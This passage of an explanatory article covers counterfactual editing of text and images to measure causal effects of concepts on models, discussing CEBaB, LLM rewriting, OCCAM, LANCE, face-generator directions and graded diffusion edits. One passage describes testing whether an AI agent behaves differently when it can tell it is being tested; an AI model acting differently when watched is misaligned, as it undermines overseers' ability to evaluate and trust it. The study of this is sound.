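| Make noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

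The real dataset, also called CEBaB, starts from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant website OpenTable. The researchers paid crowdworkers 25 cents an edit to rewrite reviews as the customer would have written them if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same. This produced a total of 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the four concepts in each text, and five workers gave it a star rating.

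In 99% of the workers' edits, most labellers agreed that the target concept had its intended value. The edits were often large. On a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1 (completely different text), the distances between originals and edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so changing one aspect of a meal sometimes meant rewriting most of the review.

The researchers used these edits to measure how much each concept affects a model and to compare this with the concept's effect on human readers. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive.

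| Concept | Change in readers' ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the four concepts in the same order as the readers, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that it captured the real effects. But its response to service was about 45% larger than the readers', and its response to ambiance was about 37% larger. A developer would not learn about these differences from the model's accuracy alone.

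These averages depend on which reviews the workers edited. Changing food from negative to unmentioned raised readers' ratings by 1.37 stars, and changing it from unmentioned to positive raised them by 1.02. These add up to 2.39 stars, but the full change from negative to positive raised ratings by 1.84. The two figures would be equal if all three averages covered the same reviews, so the sets of reviews must differ in ways that affect the averages.

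Human edits also contain unintended changes that the labellers did not catch. In one pair from the dataset, a worker had to make the ambiance negative and wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The other version, meant to express no view of the ambiance, reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Most labellers found no definite view of ambiance in the second sentence, so the edit passed. But the typical rating rose from one star to five, and in the dataset this counts as an effect of ambiance.

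In another pair, one version complains that the food was "disgusting and very unreasonable", and the version without an opinion on food drops the whole complaint. "Unreasonable" probably refers to the prices. Price is not one of the four concepts, so nobody checked whether the opinion on it had changed.

The cost of human editing limits how many concepts and kinds of text it can cover. At 25 cents each, the roughly 12,800 edits in CEBaB come to about $3,200 before any labelling, and they cover four concepts in one kind of text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, add that the reviews are short and simple, and that a worker's edit only approximates what the customer would have written. The worker wasn't at the restaurant and has to guess how a customer who was pleased with the service would have described the lobster.

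### Rewriting by a language model

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) replaced the crowdworkers with ChatGPT. Their main idea was to put the tester's causal assumptions in the prompt. The tester names the concept to change, its new value and the confounding concepts that must stay fixed. For the lobster review, she would ask ChatGPT to make the comments on service positive and preserve the review's comments on food, ambiance and noise.

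The tester also has to decide what may change along with the edited concept. In CEBaB's causal diagram, the overall star rating depends on the service, so the prompt should not ask the model to preserve the rating. To keep the lobster review at four stars, the model would have to make something else worse to offset the friendly waiter.

Whether an edit should also change mediators depends on which effect the tester wants to measure. To measure the total effect of gender on a résumé's score, she can tell the editing model that changing the gender may affect the applicant's work history. To measure the direct effect, she adds work history to the list of things to keep. Word swaps don't offer this choice because they leave the rest of the text unchanged.

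The researchers judged the rewrites by their effects on five models that predict star ratings. For each review, they measured how much ChatGPT's rewrite and the crowdworker's edit each changed a model's output, then calculated the distance between the two effects, which is zero when they are the same.

| Editor | Average distance, one rewrite | Average distance, ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
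| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| A random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

ChatGPT's rewrites came far closer to the human edits than a randomly chosen review did. T5 came closest despite being much smaller, partly because it was trained on edits by the same group of crowdworkers. It may have picked up their habits, including the bad ones. Because the score measures closeness to the human edits, an editor that makes the same unintended changes as the crowdworkers scores better than one that makes none.

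A small distance doesn't show that a rewrite is minimal either, because two texts can differ in many ways and still get the same predicted rating. Human edits weren't always small, so the tester can't use this measure to check whether a language model changes more words than it needs to.

Averaging ten rewrites reduced the distance only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28 for ChatGPT with three examples. If each rewrite made its own random errors, averaging ten would have cut those errors to about a third. Most of the remaining distance must therefore come from errors that all ten rewrites share or from peculiarities of the single human edit they are compared with.

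Gat and colleagues call a method *order-faithful* if it always ranks the effects of two changes correctly on average, and they prove that generated edits have this property. The proof assumes that an edit's errors in the tested model's output average out to zero, which can fail if the editor consistently changes something else as well. Suppose that changing food truly raises a model's output by 0.10 and changing service raises it by 0.08. If the editor also makes the whole review warmer whenever it improves the service, and the warmth adds 0.04, the measured effect of service is 0.12 and the ranking stays wrong however many rewrites the same editor produces.

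A rewritten text may be in the language model's style rather than the customer's, so it can differ from the original in more than the edited concept. Decoded images have a similar problem, since they differ from photographs in whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. One remedy is to compare two rewritten texts, so that both have the language model's style.

### Rewriting with acceptance tests

A tester can check each rewrite and discard those that fail. Gat and colleagues did some of this when they used ChatGPT's rewrites as training data for another method. They labelled the concepts in each rewrite with small classifiers and discarded the rewrite if a concept that should have stayed fixed had changed.

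*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer procedure based on this idea. The language model being tested labels the concepts, writes the edits and checks them. Before editing, it records whether each concept appears in the text and, if so, which possible answer it supports. For example, in the sentence "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", sensitivity to light supports a diagnosis of migraine.

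The procedure then works as follows:

1. It picks a concept and, at random, one of the possible answers. If the concept already supports that answer, the edit should weaken the link. Otherwise, the edit should create one.
2. The model rewrites the text to make this change, with an instruction to keep the other concepts as they are.
3. The model labels all the concepts in the new text. The edit fails if the target concept hasn't changed in the requested direction.
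4. The procedure counts how many other concepts have new labels. The edit also fails if the count exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at one or two.
5. If the edit fails, the model receives an explanation of what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. If every attempt fails, the procedure moves on to the next concept.
6. If the edit passes, the new text joins the dataset and becomes the starting point for the next edit.

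Here is how some possible rewrites of the lobster review would fare if the concepts were CEBaB's four and the goal were positive service.

| Proposed rewrite | Service positive? | Other concepts changed | Limit of zero | Limit of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but a brusque waiter. | No | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| Excellent lobster and a friendly waiter. | Yes | 1 (ambiance) | Reject | Accept |
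| Excellent lobster and decor, and a friendly waiter. | Yes | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| Excellent lobster and decor, a friendly waiter, and cheap. | Yes | 0 | Accept | Accept |

The second rewrite loses the decor but still passes with a limit of one. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues allow some changes because concepts can influence each other, and an edit that respects those influences may have to change more than one. This is sensible for their purpose of collecting a wide range of texts. But their models typically used four or five concepts, so a limit of two allows half to two-thirds of the other concepts to change. A tester who wants to measure the effect of one concept needs a stricter limit, or a list of the concepts that may change.

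The last rewrite adds a remark about price but still passes both limits, because price isn't on the list. The paper's own example has the same problem. To remove the sensitivity to light, the model might change the headache sentence to "I feel a strong headache since this morning." This also adds when the headache began. How quickly symptoms start can help distinguish influenza from other illnesses, but none of the concepts the models extracted for this task covers it.

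Even listed concepts can be hard to separate. In an example edit from the prompt for the medical task, a patient who had only fatigue and nausea also gets a throbbing headache on one side of the head that is worse in the light. According to the accompanying explanation, the edit is acceptable because it leaves the existing symptoms alone. But it also adds sensitivity to light, which all three tested models treat as a separate concept.

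Small changes can also accumulate. Each original text starts a chain of 11 rounds, and in each round the procedure tries to edit every concept once. With five concepts, that is up to 55 edits. The procedure compares each new text with the one before it in the chain, so the last text may have little in common with the first. Neighbouring texts in the chain are therefore the safest counterfactual pairs for a causal test.

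The researchers applied this procedure to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The tasks were to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and to choose the better of two answers to a question. From the edited texts, the researchers built diagrams of how the concepts lead to each model's answers. They then tested whether the concepts shown in a diagram as direct causes of something predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. In all 18 comparisons, the direct causes were better predictors on average, by 1 to 11 percentage points. For Gemini's diagnoses, predictions from the direct causes were 67% accurate, compared with 61% for the other sets.

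These results support the diagrams more than the individual edits. A concept can predict an answer without affecting it, as in the example of the coloured bars. Adding the edited texts to the original ones also improved predictions on a separate set of texts, but the researchers had expanded that set with the same procedure, which favours any model trained on similar edits.

Neither test shows whether a person would agree that an edit had changed only what it should. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do not report what share of the edits failed, and they acknowledge that having one model write and judge the edits can let mistakes through. If the model fails to identify "brusque" as a criticism of the waiter, it may both write the bad edit and approve it. The researchers suggest using human reviewers or several different models. A separate judge would help with mistakes that only one model makes,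 but it would still miss the comment on price unless someone asked about it.

### Long texts

Editing gender in a résumé raises a problem that the lobster review doesn't, because clues to the applicant's gender can be scattered throughout the text. If the applicant changes from Neil to Neila, the email address may still begin with "neil", a reference may still say "he", and the hobbies may still include captaining the men's rowing team. A program can find the name and most of the pronouns, but someone has to read the whole résumé and know what depends on gender to catch the rowing team.

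An edit that misses a passage leaves evidence of the old value in the text, which can make the measured effect too small. It also leaves a contradiction, and the model may score the applicant lower for apparent carelessness or dishonesty. The tester could then mistake this lower score for a penalty for being a woman.

Long texts make such mistakes more likely. Suppose that 20 passages in a document depend on the edited concept and that the editor handles each one correctly 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

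An edit can also create an unlikely person without contradicting anything in the text. In one loan application from the experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, an added sentence gives an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu religious affiliation, which is unusual but possible. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and some of that difference could come from surprising combinations like this one. The researchers used a language model to filter out concepts whose edits changed too many other things, but they acknowledge that unlikely combinations sometimes remain.

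A tester can keep a long document consistent by writing it from a list of facts, then changing one fact and writing it again. Toker and colleagues produce their texts in roughly this way. The method works when the tester creates the documents herself. With a real résumé, she has to list the facts it contains, mark those that depend on the edited concept and check each passage that mentions them.

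Consistency matters even more if the concept is whether a situation looks real. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. She gives it a folder of emails, invoices and files from a company called ExampleCorp, then makes a second version with a more believable name. If she changes the name in the emails but an invoice still says ExampleCorp, the second version may look less real than the first. The agent might then behave the same way in both versions because the edit failed, even if it does respond to signs of a test.

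The tester also needs to know how much the agent's behaviour changes after edits that shouldn't matter. When Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers, swapping the order of the answers changed the choice in more than 30% of cases. In the company scenario, she could replace ExampleCorp with another obviously invented name throughout the folder. If this changes the agent's behaviour as often as the believable name does, she has no evidence that realism made the difference.

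## Editing a concept in an image

Editing an image requires new pixels, for example to fill the space left by a deleted dog or to draw longer hair over a person's shoulders. Editing methods differ in where these pixels come from and in which edits the tester can request. The most limited methods can only delete objects, while the most flexible follow written instructions and can make an edit weaker or stronger.

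### Removing an object and filling the gap

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "macaw" or "volleyball", by removing concepts from pictures. Given a picture, a language model lists the concepts in it, for example "eye", "beak" and "feathers". A second network marks the pixels that belong to each concept. A third, LaMa, erases the marked pixels for one concept at a time and fills the hole to match its surroundings. The classifier is then run on each new picture.

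The effect of a concept is the classifier's original score for the class it chose, minus its score for that class after the concept is removed from the image. If the score for "macaw" falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when the beak is removed, the effect is 0.20, a drop of 25%. Measuring the effect requires only black-box access to the classifier.

Russo and colleagues tested each of three classifiers on 15,380 images. They compared their concepts with those from CE-FAM, which locates concepts using a network's internal activations, and removed both sets of concepts in the same way.

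| Classifier | Average drop per concept: OCCAM | CE-FAM | Largest drop per image: OCCAM | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47% | 44% | 94% | 84% |
| ResNet18 | 52% | 49% | 96% | 88% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50% | 46% | 96% | 87% |

OCCAM also found at least one removable concept in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

The largest drops are less informative than they look, because the list of concepts can include the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise. In the paper's macaw example, the concepts with very large effects include "parrot", "tropical bird" and "macaw". Removing the macaw leaves only branches, so any accurate classifier would change its answer. Removing the beak or the eye had little effect, which is more useful to know, although both parts are small.

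Removing a concept from an image also adds new content where the concept was. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "living room", and the tester uses LaMa to remove a dog that hides part of the floor. If LaMa paints carpet, the "living room" score may not change. If it paints something like tiles, the score may fall because tiles suggest a bathroom, and the tester will record this as an effect of the dog. The classifier may also react to blur in the filled area or to the dog's shadow, if it remains. Covering the dog with a grey rectangle avoids inventing a floor, but the result doesn't look like a normal photograph.

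Disturbances like these don't cancel out in OCCAM's averages because its formula for the percentage drop counts any rise in the score as zero. If the fillings alone raised the score by 10% in half the images and lowered it by 10% in the other half, the average drop would be 5%.

To rule out such artefacts, Russo and colleagues measured how much the edited images, as a collection, differ from the originals. They got 0.76 for one dataset and 1.20 for the other, on a standard measure where zero means no difference, and concluded that the concepts themselves caused the drops. That conclusion is too strong, because two collections can be very similar overall even if the filling misleads the classifier in many individual pictures. A more direct check would be to erase and fill a region of the same size that doesn't contain the concept, and see how far the score falls.

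Removing concepts one at a time can also miss causes that substitute for each other. If a classifier answers "kitchen" whenever a picture contains an oven or a fridge, removing just one from a picture with both changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Russo and colleagues tested the effect of removing several concepts together on five models that match images with text descriptions. They ranked the concepts by influence, adjusting for size, and removed up to three of the top ones from each image. The accuracy of one model, CLIP ViT-B/16, fell from 69% to 23% after one removal, 11% after two and 7% after three. SigLIP kept the most accuracy, though its accuracy still fell from 78% to 14%, and Russo and colleagues suggest that it relies on more of the image. Comparing these falls with those from removing randomly chosen regions of equal size would help to interpret them.

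Removal works only for concepts that occupy a definite region, and OCCAM discards any concept that the second network can't mark. Even when the network marks a region, that region may contain more than the concept. For example, "youth" was one of SigLIP's most influential concepts for the volleyball class. The procedure can't erase a player's youth without erasing the player, so it presumably erased young people.

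### Moving along a direction in an image generator

To change a property such as age or skin tone, the tester has to redraw the object. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) does this with StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a long list of numbers into a realistic face. Changing the numbers changes the face, but no single number controls age or hair length.

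The researchers therefore generated many random faces and paid people to rate them. For each attribute, they fitted a simple model to predict the rating from the numbers. The attribute's *direction* is the combination of changes to the numbers that raises the predicted rating fastest. Moving a face a little way along the "age" direction should make it look slightly older.

Directions for different attributes usually overlap. Suppose the generator used only two numbers, with the predicted skin tone equal to the first and the predicted hair length equal to 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Raising the first number by 1 would darken the skin but also raise the predicted hair length by 0.6. Lowering the second number by 0.75 at the same time would cancel that increase. Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected all their directions in this way. The correction keeps only the *predicted*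 hair length constant, so the hair in the picture may still change.

The researchers produced 1,000 sets of eight faces, with each set covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People then rated all 8,000 images for these attributes and for others that the edits were not supposed to change, such as age, make-up and facial hair. The researchers used these ratings instead of the intended values because people sometimes saw a man where the edit was meant to produce a woman. The faces don't belong to real people, so "gender" here means the gender an observer would report.

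This experiment followed up an earlier study of three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. On portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, the systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so hair length was a possible confounder. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers of their own and found the same pattern of errors on the portraits. In their controlled experiment, however, they attributed the classifiers' errors to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, not to skin colour.

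For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of women with short hair and 2% of women with long hair, whatever their skin tone. If 70% of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair and only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rates are 14.6% and 3.8%. A controlled experiment would trace this disparity to hair length, because changing only a woman's skin tone would have no effect on the classifier. Its developers would therefore do better to add pictures of women with short hair than pictures of dark-skinned women in general. But the classifier would still misclassify dark-skinned women like those in the test set nearly four times as often as the light-skinned women.

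The lack of a skin colour effect is also a narrow finding. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial systems, which may behave differently from their two classifiers. They also noticed that StyleGAN2 tends to generate Caucasian-looking faces because its training photographs tended to show such faces. Human ratings helped them generate more varied faces, but some of the edited faces may have combined dark skin with features more common among Europeans. A classifier could do well on those faces and still do badly on photographs of African women.

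*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the approach to face recognition. The approach is still limited to what the image generator can produce, and each new attribute requires its own set of human ratings.

### Changing one thing in a caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs of almost anything by changing a caption. One network writes a caption for the photograph, a language model changes one part of the caption, and an image generator redraws the photograph to match.

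The generator is a *diffusion model*. To train one, developers take ordinary pictures and add random noise in many small steps until only noise remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise added at each step. To create a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise the network predicts until a clean image appears. The network also receives a caption that influences its predictions, so the same starting noise can become a husky or a schnauzer, depending on the caption.

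Changing one word of a caption can make an image generator produce a completely different picture, which would be useless for a causal test. To guard against this, LANCE first works backwards from the photograph to a pattern of noise from which the generator would redraw the same photograph. Then, when it runs the generator with the new caption, it reuses some of the original run's internal maps linking words to places in the image. This keeps most of the layout in place.

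The language model can change the subject of the caption, another object, an adjective, the background, or the type of image (from a photo to a painting, for example). It must not change the class that the classifier is supposed to recognise. Prabhu and colleagues applied LANCE to photographs from 15 classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context and measured how often four models gave the right answer.

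| Model | Original photographs | Redrawn with the same caption | One random word changed | One planned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Redrawing a photograph without changing its caption had almost no effect on accuracy. This control shows that passing a photograph through the generator does not in itself make the models much less accurate. It can't show that the edits are harmless, because a redrawn photograph stays much closer to the original than an edited one does.

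The planned changes lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, but some of this drop may come from edits that changed the right answer. In one case, LANCE turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labeled "space bar", which made the label wrong. Fifteen people reviewed a sample of 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95%. If the label was wrong for the other 5%, a model that was right about 80% of the time would lose about 4 points without making any new mistakes. ResNet-50 lost 5.8 points and ConvNeXt only 4.2. The sample is too small for an exact correction, but the models may be less sensitive to context than the table suggests.

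Individual edits are easier to interpret than the totals. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but no longer recognised it when LANCE changed the dogs to schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few schnauzers pulling sleds. A tester can check that the sled is still there in the edited picture and repeat the edit on other sleds.

A caption edit can also bring in associations from the generator's training data. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the person became muscular and looked male. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race, and making someone "stylish" could add make-up. Each one-word edit changed the picture in several ways, so a tester who recorded only the caption would attribute the whole effect to the person's occupation or style.

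Editing an object can also change its surroundings. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, and note that recolouring an object often alters details around it. They test segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, so even small leaks could distort the results. They therefore also give their editor a mask of the object to help confine the change to it. This works for colour and material. To change an object's size or position, they cut it out, rescale or move it, and have a diffusion model fill in the background, which brings back the problem of filling in missing parts of an image.

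### Following an instruction

Newer editors take a photograph and an instruction such as "make the traffic light green". The tester doesn't need a caption for the whole scene and can ask to add, remove or alter almost anything visible.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) uses such editors to test the explanations of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers ask a model a question about an image, then ask it to explain its answer. Another language model picks out the visual concepts that the explanation cites and writes instructions for changing them. The editor changes one concept, and the researchers ask the original question again.

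In one example, a model identifies a racket and gives its strings as the reason. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like a table tennis bat's. The model gives the same answer and still mentions the strings, so its explanation can't be based on what is now in the picture.

A model can pass the test without changing its answer. For example, a model that recognises a car from the headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise it after an edit removes the headlights, as long as its explanation no longer cites them. After each edit, a language model judges whether the new answer fits the edited image and whether the new explanation relies only on things still in the image. The edit scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

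The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs. Of these, 160 need general knowledge, 80 concern driving and 60 concern the position and orientation of objects. The researchers edited up to two concepts per image, one after the other. The table shows the pass rate for each criterion after the first edit, and the combined score over both edits.

| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Combined score (95% interval) |
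|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 (0.55–0.65) |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 (0.51–0.62) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 (0.42–0.53) |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 (0.38–0.49) |

Even the best of the six models failed on about 40% of edits. Every model did worst on questions about position and orientation, where combined scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.43. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

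The exact scores depend on which language model extracts the concepts and judges the answers. When Ding and colleagues replaced this model, Gemini's score fell from about 0.60 to about 0.54. Using a different image editor changed it by only 0.01. Two human annotators agreed on 88 cases, and the automatic score matched their verdict in 83 of them. This is good evidence that the overall failure rate is real, but not that Gemini is better than GLM, because their scores differ by only 0.03, which is less than the typical variation between repeated runs.

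These scores don't measure causal effects. A model that notices every edit and invents a new, plausible reason each time would get a perfect score, even if neither reason affected its answers. A model can also fail because it didn't perceive the change. Qwen3-VL-8B counted a vehicle's wheel axles correctly in 69% of 48 photographs but in only 34.5% of their edited versions. It may have answered from its expectations about such vehicles, or the edited vehicles may have been harder to read. Ding and colleagues say that their method does not recover a model's internal reasoning, and that a pass means only that they found no inconsistency.

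To measure a concept's effect, a tester can use the same kind of edit but should record whether the answer changed instead of whether it was consistent. The edits would also need to be narrower. In one driving scene, the instruction changes a grey car into a red bicycle with a person holding it upright. This is enough to check whether the model still mentions a car. But if the model's answer to "Is it safe to turn?" changes, the cause could be the type of vehicle, its colour or the new pedestrian.

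The automatic check on the edits would not catch this. It requires more than 10% of the pixels inside the target region to change, and fewer than 30% of those outside it. If the target covers a tenth of the picture, up to 27% of the picture can change elsewhere, nearly three times the area of the target. The check agreed with the two annotators about which edits were valid in 90% and 95% of cases, so either the edits rarely came close to these limits or the annotators accepted those that did. A causal test needs a stricter limit, because a small change in the background can alter the model's answer.

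### Editing by degrees

Editing an image to turn a brown dog black shows the tested model's output for only those two colors. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler also measure the output for intermediate edits, which they make by varying how strongly an instruction-based diffusion model follows the instruction.

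At each step, such a model predicts the noise twice, once with the instruction and once without it. The program then combines the two predictions:

prediction used = prediction without + s × (prediction with − prediction without)

If s is 0, the instruction has no influence. If s is 1, the program uses the prediction made with the instruction, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the predictions with and without it. Penzel and Denzler raise s from 1 to 15 in steps to get a series of pictures in which, for example, a dog's fur gradually darkens. They run the tested model on each picture and plot its output.

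They illustrate the advantage with a model that estimates age from photographs. The estimate may rise as a young person's hair goes from brown to grey, then fall as the hair goes from grey to white, because some young people bleach theirs. The table shows this pattern and two others, using invented probabilities that the person is over 50.

| Pattern | Brown | Greying | Grey | Light grey | White | White minus brown | Average size of a step |
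|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sudden jump | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rise and fall | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

A tester who compares only brown hair with white hair finds no effect in the last row, although hair colour affects this model more than it affects the others. Penzel and Denzler's score, which is roughly the last column, is the average steepness of the curve, whether it goes up or down. The score detects the rise and fall but doesn't distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump, so the tester should look at the curve as well, which also shows where the model's decision flips.

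The score ignores direction, so random fluctuations in the output add to it instead of cancelling out. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the real order gives a score that chance would rarely produce.

The researchers tested the method on three networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), reports that the network trained on dark cats was right 94% of the time on similar pictures but only 46% when the colours were reversed. When they gradually darkened a light dog, the predictions of both biased networks changed with the fur colour. The unbiased network predicted "dog" throughout.

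For that one picture, the biased networks' scores (0.0109 and 0.0110) were close to the unbiased network's (0.0099). The unbiased network's confidence that the animal was a dog fell, but its answer never changed. The difference was clearer over all the test pictures of dark cats, where the biased networks scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the unbiased one scored 0.0015. For a yes/no decision, the tester therefore needs to know both whether the answer flipped and how steep the curve was.

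Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to an output. The task was to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the two biased networks, their score was right 84% and 82% of the time, compared with 68% and 67% for the best saliency method. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the network's outputs on the edited pictures, which include the answer it is supposed to predict.

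Equal steps in s may not produce equal steps in fur colour. The editor might barely change the dog's fur until s reaches 5 and then turn it black all at once. The tested network's output would then jump at 5 even if the network responded smoothly to colour. To tell whether a jump comes from the editor or the network, the tester can measure the brightness of the fur in each picture and plot the output against brightness instead of s.

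Two of Penzel and Denzler's experiments avoid the problem by not using a generator. Some collections of skin photographs include colourful patches next to harmless moles but not next to melanomas, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign of health. The researchers pasted patches into pictures of melanomas and increased the patches' opacity from 0 to 100%, so they knew exactly which pixels changed and by how much. A network trained on data with this flaw came to classify the melanomas as healthy. Its average score was 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for the same type of network trained on photographs without patches.

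In the other experiment, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus rotating on a turntable, and measured how well CLIP matched each photograph to the animal's name. The match was best when the toy stood sideways to the camera and worst when it faced towards or away from it. Photographing a real object from many angles takes more work than typing an instruction to an image generator, but it changes the pose without any risk that the generator will also alter the animal's appearance.

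The effect of editing a picture may change as a model is trained further. In another experiment, the researchers changed the hair colour in a photograph of one young person and measured the effect on a network's output after each of 100 rounds of training. The effect rose and fell repeatedly, even late in training, although the network classified the original photograph correctly every time. A developer who updates a model should therefore repeat the tests.

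### Which concepts each method can edit

| Concept | Suitable methods | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An object's presence | Removal, instructions | The filling or the new object affects the output |
| Colour and material | Captions or instructions, with a mask; graded edits | The change spreads to the surroundings |
| Position and size | Cutting out and moving the object | Someone must invent the background behind it |
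| Pose | Photographs from several angles; instructions | Photographs take work, and an editor may redraw the object |
| Age, skin tone or hair length | Directions in a face generator | Other facial features change too |
| Lighting and weather | Captions, graded edits | The whole picture changes, so a mask is no help |
| Abstract qualities | None reliably | The editor decides what the word means |

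Abstract qualities are the hardest to edit because they have no agreed appearance. If a tester asks an image editor to make a job applicant's photograph "more professional", the editor may add a suit, tidy the hair, blur the background and make the person look older. A direction based on people's ratings of professionalism would have the same problem, since it would include whatever the raters associated with the word, possibly including gender. The tester can get a clearer answer by testing the visible parts separately, starting with the suit, though each result will apply only to the part tested, just as the result of a name test applies only to names.

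## Which other features of an image should change with the edited one

When a face in a photograph is edited to look older, the hair should stay as it is if the test measures the direct effect of age. If the test measures the total effect, the hair should turn grey in some of the edited photographs but not all.

An ordinary image editor can rely only on the correlations in its training pictures. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, describe a collection of faces in which most of the older people are men and most of the younger ones are women. An editor trained on it may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older. An editor designed to preserve everything except the requested feature avoids this mistake, but it may never turn her hair grey. In early experiments for *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025)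 also found that editing a person's smile sometimes unintentionally removed their glasses or some of their hair.

The tester needs a causal diagram to decide what should change. In this case, the diagram has an arrow from age to grey hair but none between age and gender, which are correlated only because of how the photographs were collected. An edit that makes someone older may therefore turn their hair grey but must not change their gender.

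### The three steps of a counterfactual

A *counterfactual* describes how one particular case would have turned out if something about it had been different. With a structural causal model, the tester can work it out in three steps, which researchers call abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the random noise that lies behind the actual image.
2. Set the concept to its new value, whatever normally determines it.
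3. Recompute everything downstream of the concept, using the same noise as before.

The noise stands for whatever is particular to this image, such as the shape of the face, so reusing it keeps the person the same. Toker and colleagues use the same steps to produce texts.

Pan and Bareinboim work through an example with three variables: gender, age and grey hair. In their invented population, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Suppose two biased coins are tossed in advance for each person. The "young" coin lands on grey 20% of the time and the "old" coin 40% of the time. The person's age determines which coin sets their hair colour.

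For a photograph of a young man without grey hair, the tester infers in the first step that his "young" coin didn't land on grey. She learns nothing about his "old" coin, so its chance of grey is still 40%. In the second step, she sets his age to old. In the third, she recomputes his other features. His gender doesn't depend on his age, so he is still a man. His hair now depends on the "old" coin, so it should be grey in 40% of such edits.

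### Two processes that agree on every photograph

The first step requires the equations behind the image, and nobody knows the real equations for human faces. Learning them from photographs doesn't solve the problem, because different equations can produce exactly the same photographs.

In a second process, one coin gives 20% of people grey hair, whatever their age. Old people also get a second coin, which turns their hair grey 25% of the time. So 20% of young people have grey hair, as do 40% of old people (20% from the first coin, plus a quarter of the remaining 80% from the second). The percentages and the causal diagram are the same as before. But if a young man without grey hair becomes old, only the second coin can turn his hair grey, so the chance is 25% instead of 40%.

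The difference is easier to see with 100 young men, all of whom the tester makes old:

| | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Grey while young | 20 | 20 |
| Grey when old | 40 | 40 |
| Of the 20 already grey, still grey | 8 | 20 |
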